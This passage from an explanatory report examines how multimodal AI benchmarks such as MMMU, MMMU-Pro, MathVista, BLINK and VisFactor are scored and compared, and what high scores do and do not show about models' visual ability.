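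| Separate images or one joined image | BLINK visual correspondence, GPT-4V | 37.2%, 25.0% | 12.2 |
| Letter matching alone or with GPT-4 | MMBench, VisualGLM-6B | 39.9%, 63.1% | 23.2 |

Most of these models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less affected. But the table shows why a benchmark's name isn't enough to identify a test. EvalScope's documentation lists four-option, ten-option and image-only formats under the name *MMMU-Pro*. Confusing MMMU with its successor, MMMU-Pro, is at least as serious, since the *MMMU-Pro* paper reports that models scored between 16.8 and 26.9 points lower on the newer test.

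Vals AI tested nine models with and without their reasoning mode. All nine scored higher with it, by 1.3 to 9.4 points (median 3.6). The mode itself may not explain the whole gain, because it came with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, twice the usual 8,192. The models were instructed to think step by step in both settings.

More reasoning doesn't help on every kind of image question. DatBench compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a standard one and one trained to reason at length. On a group of mathematics and logic tests that includes MathVista and MathVerse, the reasoning version scored 47.5% and the standard one 44.7%. On tests of reading text in photographs, the reasoning version scored 34.5% and the standard one 59.1%. DatBench attributes such drops to unproductive loops of reasoning, though its limit of 4,096 tokens may have made the drops larger by cutting off some answers.

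Two models' scores aren't directly comparable if only one model can run code, draw figures, or crop and enlarge parts of an image. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91% on MathVerse with geometry software, 3.5 points above its score on Wizwand's leaderboard, but different people ran the two tests, so the difference doesn't isolate the software's effect. Image size also matters, because joining several pictures into one can leave fewer pixels for each. This may explain part of GPT-4V's drop on BLINK.

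The method used to extract answers can still affect newer models' scores. In the MMStar audit, a letter-matching program found no option letter in 10.3% of GPT-5-nano's replies to questions with images, because the model answered in prose. A language model could read many of these replies. Marking all of them wrong could lower GPT-5-nano's score by up to 10 points. For the two open models in the audit, letter matching and the language model gave identical marks on every item.

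Some low scores on Vals AI's list probably come from failed runs. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.77%, below the 24.9% expected from random choice, while Qwen 3.5 Flash, from the same family, scored 81.91%. Grok 4.5 scored 61.79%, about 21 points below Grok 4.3, and took almost 12 minutes per question on average. Unreadable or unfinished replies are a more plausible cause than a sudden loss of ability.

### Two testers, one benchmark

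The combined effect of such choices shows up when two groups test the same models. Asadi et al. and Vals AI both used the four-option version of MMMU-Pro.

| Model | Asadi and colleagues | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 83.2% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 81.3% | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 87.5% | 6.5 |

Sampling error can't explain gaps this large on about 1,700 questions. The groups used different prompts, and their reasoning settings and model releases may have differed too. Vals AI, for example, lists an experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

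Both groups rank the three models in the same order, but GPT-5.1 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8.0 points in one test and by 1.8 in the other. Comparing GPT-5.1's score from Asadi and colleagues with Gemini 2.5 Pro's from Vals AI would put Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.3 points ahead.

Results from developers need the same care, since a company can choose settings that suit its own model. Yue and colleagues mark developers' results with an asterisk on the MMMU leaderboard and keep validation, test and MMMU-Pro scores in separate columns. In their own tests, when a model had no default prompt, they tried different prompts on the validation set and kept the one that worked best, which can make those models' validation scores slightly too high.

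### What a reported score must state

A reader can compare two scores if both reports give the following details:

- the benchmark's version, the set of items and their number, and the answer format
- the exact model release, its reasoning setting, the output limit and any tools
- the prompt, and the size and arrangement of the images
- the method of extracting answers, and the share of refusals and unreadable replies
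- the number of answers per item, the temperature and the scoring rule
- the standard error, adjusted for related items where there are any

Vals AI reports much of this for MMMU-Pro, including the prompt, the token limits, the single attempt per question and a standard error of about 1 point. Miller also recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores when claiming that one model beats another.

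Publishing every answer would let readers calculate these themselves. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMMU_DEV_VAL* collection already has answers from 253 test-takers to the 1,050 items in MMMU's development and validation sets. It doesn't include individual marks, so anyone who wants a paired comparison must first score the answers against the key.

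## What a high score shows about ability

A score can be precise and fairly compared with other scores without supporting the claim that someone bases on it. A person may get the same mark on a written driving test every week, but a high mark doesn't show that they can park a car.

### Reliability and validity

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, uses two terms from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results when someone repeats it, and valid if it measures the ability it is meant to. The driving test is reliable but isn't a valid test of parking.

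Image benchmarks rank models fairly reliably. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, drew random samples of items from 18 benchmarks, including MMBench, MMMU and BLINK. For most of the benchmarks, half the items gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a correlation above 0.95. Some agreement is inevitable because the full set includes that half. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show which ability the ranking reflects.

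*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, distinguishes several kinds of evidence of validity. The examples in the table apply these kinds to image benchmarks.

| Kind of evidence | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the subject? | MMMU covers 30 subjects, but not law |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with those on tests of the same ability? | Models that do well on MathVerse should do well on other geometry tests with diagrams |
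| Discriminant | Do scores agree less with those on tests of other abilities? | BLINK scores should agree less with scores on written history questions |
| Predictive | Do scores forecast performance in practice? | Models with high MMMU scores in medicine should make fewer mistakes on hospital scans |

The validity of a benchmark score depends on what it is used to claim. For example, a high MMMU score is good evidence that a model can answer university exam questions, but weaker evidence that it can interpret a new patient's scan.

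Many benchmark makers are vague about what their benchmarks measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far in concluding that many benchmarks are largely useless, because a test can measure something well even if its makers never showed that it did.

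### From a right answer to a correctly read image

A right answer about a picture seems to show that the model saw the picture correctly. The inference has three premises:

1. The model gave the right answer.
2. Nobody can reach that answer without the image.
3. A model that misread the image would have answered wrongly.

Premise 2 is false for many items. For example, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Premise 3 can fail even when an item requires its image.

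Kanade and Ganu (2026) tested premise 3 in *Do You See Me*, using 150 logic puzzles made of shapes and patterns, 15 from MathVista and 135 from another benchmark, LogicVista. Such puzzles need little specialist knowledge, so mistakes in seeing the picture are easier to separate from gaps in knowledge. For each puzzle, they wrote an extra question about the picture, such as how many triangles it contained. Models sometimes solved a puzzle but got the question about its picture wrong.

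The researchers then labelled the errors in the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the puzzles. Of its correct answers, 29.0% contained a visual error, 16.2% contained only mistakes in logic or arithmetic, and 54.8% contained no error. These percentages are possible only if the number of correct answers is a multiple of 31, so there were at most 124, and the margin of error on the 29.0% is at least 8 points.

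*Perception-R1* (2025) gives a fuller breakdown for 50 problems. It covers a model before and after training that rewarded only right final answers.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, image read correctly | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| Before training, image misread | 11 | 17 | 39% |
| After training, image read correctly | 23 | 1 | 96% |
| After training, image misread | 15 | 11 | 58% |

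The model was much less likely to answer correctly when it misread the image, so a right answer is modest evidence that it read the image correctly. Before training, it read the image correctly in 44% of all the problems and in 63% of those it solved. After training, it solved eight more problems, which raised its score from 60% to 76%, but it misread only two fewer images.

Studies of wrong answers offer some support for premise 3. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* attributes 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers on MathVista to misread images. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) attributes 67.0% of errors to perception in a similar analysis. Misreading images causes many wrong answers, but these studies leave out cases where a model misread the image and still answered correctly.

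Written reasoning may also be a poor record of what a model saw. In the mirage study, models described images they had never received, so a model might also misdescribe an image it used correctly. Kanade and Ganu partly address this by asking separate questions. A model that can't count the triangles when asked directly probably didn't register all of them, although it may have solved the puzzle from other details.

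A right answer shows more about ability when the question has no options to choose from, when models rarely answer it correctly without the image, and when a small misreading would change the answer. MathVista's bar chart question, whose answer is 47.6, meets the first and third conditions, while a yes-or-no question meets neither.

### People and models on twelve visual tasks

To measure perception more directly, Kanade and Ganu also built a benchmark of 1,758 images and 2,612 questions. A program generates the images, so the researchers can control their difficulty. The benchmark covers seven skills, drawn from tests that psychologists use with people. Five of the skills are tested in both flat drawings and realistic 3D scenes, which makes twelve tasks.

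Fifteen people practised on seven examples of each task, then answered two randomly chosen questions at each combination of difficulty settings. The table compares their accuracy in per cent with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the 11 models on average.

| Skill | Task | People, flat | Model, flat | People, 3D | Model, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | Count shapes of a given colour | 100.0 | 88.7 | 96.1 | 89.4 |
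| Shape discrimination | Identify or count shapes in a cluttered scene | 89.7 | 40.8 | 96.4 | 85.3 |
| Letters | Read letters shown in unusual ways | 84.9 | 35.8 | 99.6 | 17.7 |
| Form constancy | Find the group that matches, among slightly altered ones | 98.2 | 79.6 | 97.0 | 25.8 |
| Spatial grids | Work out how objects are arranged in a grid | 93.3 | 39.7 | 98.2 | 47.1 |
| Figure and ground | Find a pattern against a noisy background | 98.5 | 34.4 | not tested | not tested |
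| Visual closure | Choose the option that completes a partial shape | 94.7 | 72.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Average | | 94.2 | 56.0 | 97.5 | 53.1 |

People averaged 95.8% over the two settings and the model averaged 54.5%, although the top models score below 50% according to the paper's abstract. The model came close to people in linking shapes to colours and did worst at reading letters in 3D scenes. On 3D form constancy, it did about as well as random guessing among four options.

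That 3D result may be weak evidence of visual ability, because the small model Llama 3.2 11B scored 90.0% on the same task and 22.2% on the flat version. A preference for particular option letters could explain the gap. The averages also depend on the difficulty range, which the researchers set by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

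Kanade and Ganu also turned the flat shape task into a multiple-choice test, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 41.8%. They think the model exploited cues in the options, but guessing could explain the rise just as well. If each question had four options, a model that knew 23.2% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 23.2% + 76.8%/4, or 42.4%.

### From beating the human baseline to expert ability

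Developers often present a score above the human baseline as a sign of expert ability. That inference also needs three premises:

1. The baseline represents experts.
2. The people and the model took the same test under similar conditions.
3. Anyone, or any model, that answers such questions well can also do expert work.

Premise 1 depends on who took the test.

| Benchmark | Who answered | Conditions | Human score | What a higher score shows |
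|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 90 final-year students, three per subject | Own subject only, with textbooks but no internet | 76.2% to 88.6% | Better results on exam questions than students close to graduating |
| MathVista | Online workers with at least a high school diploma | 20 minutes for five questions and two qualifying problems | 60.3% | Better results than ordinary adults working fairly quickly |
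| BLINK | Two of the paper's coauthors | No time limit mentioned | 95.7%, without the IQ test | Better results than two careful people who knew the test |

None of the three groups consisted of practising professionals, and BLINK doesn't test expertise at all.

MMMU-Pro's human scores of 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4% are estimates from the same MMMU students' answers, not new measurements. One assumption behind them is that people do equally well when the question is inside the image. MathVerse offers some support for this, since its students scored 68.3% with the question as text and 66.7% with it in the image.

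These estimates apply to the ten-option format. The comparable estimates for Vals AI's four-option results are 75.4%, 82.1% and 88.6%. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 90.6% is clearly above the middle estimate, by 8.5 points, but only 2.0 points above the highest, which is based on 577 questions. That 2.0-point difference is within the margin of error, which is about 2.9 points if the two scores are independent.

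Premise 3 raises a different problem. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that a lawyer's job isn't to "answer bar exam questions all day". An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one accepted answer, whereas a professional often has to decide which facts to collect, and sometimes whether the question makes sense.

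A test can predict who will do a job well without resembling the job, and professions use exams for this reason. But a person who passes a medical exam has usually also examined patients and worked under supervision, so the exam result isn't the only evidence of their skill. A model can have the exam knowledge without any of that experience. Comparing models' exam scores with their results on real cases could show whether the scores predict good work.

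The best argument for the inference is breadth. The human score on MMMU is the average for a team of 30 people, each tested in their own subject. A single student who scored 82.6% in their own subject and 40% in each of the other 29 would average about 41%. A model that scores above the team's average probably has broader exam knowledge than any single person, which could be valuable in work that crosses subjects, even if specialists outperform the model in each one.

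Whether a model used the image also matters less here than it did for the first inference. A model that identifies the disease from a written case description has shown medical knowledge, even if it did not use the scan. Memorised answers would still be a problem, because they do not show knowledge or reasoning that would carry over to a new case.

### From a high total to general visual skill

The last inference is the broadest. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI testing, reports an argument by Raji and colleagues that poor validity is most troublesome when a benchmark promises to measure general abilities. For image benchmarks, the inference runs as follows:

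1. The model has a high total on one or more of the five benchmarks.
2. Models with high totals also do well on other visual tasks.
3. They do well because they see well, and not only because they know more or reason better.

If all three premises are true, a high total is a sign of general visual skill.

#### Whether scores move together

Published correlations cover only some of the five benchmarks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared how 37 models ranked on MathVista, MathVerse and two other mathematics benchmarks. MathVista's rankings matched the others least closely. The match improved when the researchers removed MathVista's general questions about images, and improved again when they also removed a set of questions about simple computer-drawn objects. They call such questions noise, but these may be some of the most relevant questions for measuring general visual skill.

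Correlations between skills also depend on which models researchers compare. Among the 50 weakest models on MMBench V1.1, most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6. Among the 50 strongest, the correlations were noticeably lower, and celebrity recognition was largely independent of the other skills. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that weak models improve at everything together, while strong models differ more in what they do well. Part of the difference may be statistical, because chance reorders models more easily when their scores are close. A high total is therefore weaker evidence of each separate skill among leading models than across the whole field.

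High correlations would support premise 2 but not premise 3. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, starting from collections of tests for language models. On the 17 benchmarks of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, rankings often agreed as closely between tests of different abilities as between tests of the same ability. Sometimes they agreed more closely between tests with the same question format or scoring method than between tests of the same ability. If image benchmarks behave similarly, a model with a high score on one will probably do well on others too, but the score won't show that vision is the reason.

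Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a hint of this in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*. They built VisFactor, a benchmark based on 20 visual subtests from a set of psychological tests published in 1976. Scores on VisFactor correlated with scores on MMMU-Pro at 0.81. But the correlation was higher, at 0.91, for a subtest on how groups of things overlap, which depends mostly on knowing what the words mean.

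Models with higher MathVista scores tended to do worse on VisFactor, with a correlation of −0.49. Yuan, Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that the two tests measure different abilities, but unrelated abilities would give a correlation near zero. An unusual selection of models is a more likely explanation, since some of the correlations were calculated from only a few models.

#### More reasoning with the same eyes

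If a model's score rises when it reasons for longer about the same images, better reasoning is the likely cause. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues tested five models on MMGist at low and high reasoning effort. The higher effort added 10.2 points in science and mathematics and 6.2 in expert knowledge, but only 1.5 in visual perception.

However, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's score on VisFactor from 19.9% to 30.2%. Nearly half of the gain came from the subtest on overlapping groups, where accuracy rose from 3.3% to 96.7%, but the other 19 subtests still gained about 6 points on average. In one of these, which asks how a folded and punched sheet of paper would look when unfolded, the model went from no correct answers to 5 out of 20. Reasoning can therefore help with some spatial problems, although it can't recover details the model missed in the image.

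Long reasoning can also make a model rely less on the image. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested how well Qwen2.5-VL-7B could judge statements about an image at different points in its reasoning. As the reasoning went on, accuracy fell towards 50%, the level expected from guessing. Training designed to keep the model focused on the image prevented this drop, and accuracy stayed at around 90%.

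#### High scorers on newer visual tests

VisFactor is the most direct check of whether high-scoring models have general visual skill. Its subtests include comparing rotated cubes, finding a hidden figure, recognising a partly erased word and planning a route on a map. Thirty-one university students answered a sample of the questions, with three students answering each one. The next table shows the students' VisFactor score beside the middle human estimate for MMMU-Pro, and adds three models that Vals AI also tested.

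| Test-taker | MMMU-Pro, four options | VisFactor |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 82.1% (estimated) | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 45.8% |

The models scored close to or above the students on MMMU-Pro, but far below them on VisFactor. The two benchmarks used different groups of students, and VisFactor's scoring is much stricter. It gives credit only when all the answers in a related set are correct, which lowers the chance level to 2.9%. On three subtests, Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave the same reply to a statement and its opposite in more than 80% of pairs, so its low score reflects inconsistent answers as well as poor vision.

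Strict scoring makes small weaknesses look larger. GPT-5.5, the best model in the study, answered 88.1% of individual questions about rotated cards correctly, but got all eight questions right for only 50% of the cards, compared with 83.3% for the students. GPT-5.5's overall VisFactor score was 55.9%.

Other results suggest that models have real difficulty with seeing. GPT-4o copied a line pattern perfectly when given the coordinates as text, but only 6.2% of the time when given the picture. In a memory test, GPT-4.1 was shown 80 pictures, each paired with a number. It recalled 92.9% of the numbers when the pictures showed everyday objects and 33.3% when they showed abstract lines. This fits the finding by Shahgir and colleagues that models match points better when the points have names.

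These weaknesses may not last. VisFactor scores stayed near 25% for most of 2025, then rose quickly, and GPT-5.5 was released only about five months after GPT-5.1. Yuan, Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to developers' growing attention to basic visual skills. Their results don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which may have closed much of the remaining gap.

Models also score unevenly across skills on other tests. On MMGist's filtered items, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.3% on reading diagrams and text but 40.4% on visual logic. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues attribute 41.5% of its errors across the benchmark to faulty reasoning from correctly perceived images and 22.8% to perception. Perception was no longer the main source of error for this model, at least on those items.

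Practical work makes demands that none of the five benchmarks includes. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* lists multi-step tool use, decision-making under uncertainty and completion of a whole task. A model that helps repair a machine, for instance, might have to notice that a photograph is too blurry to use, ask for another one and compare it with the manual. A high MMMU score is a reason to try the model on that job, but only results from repairs would show how often it succeeds.
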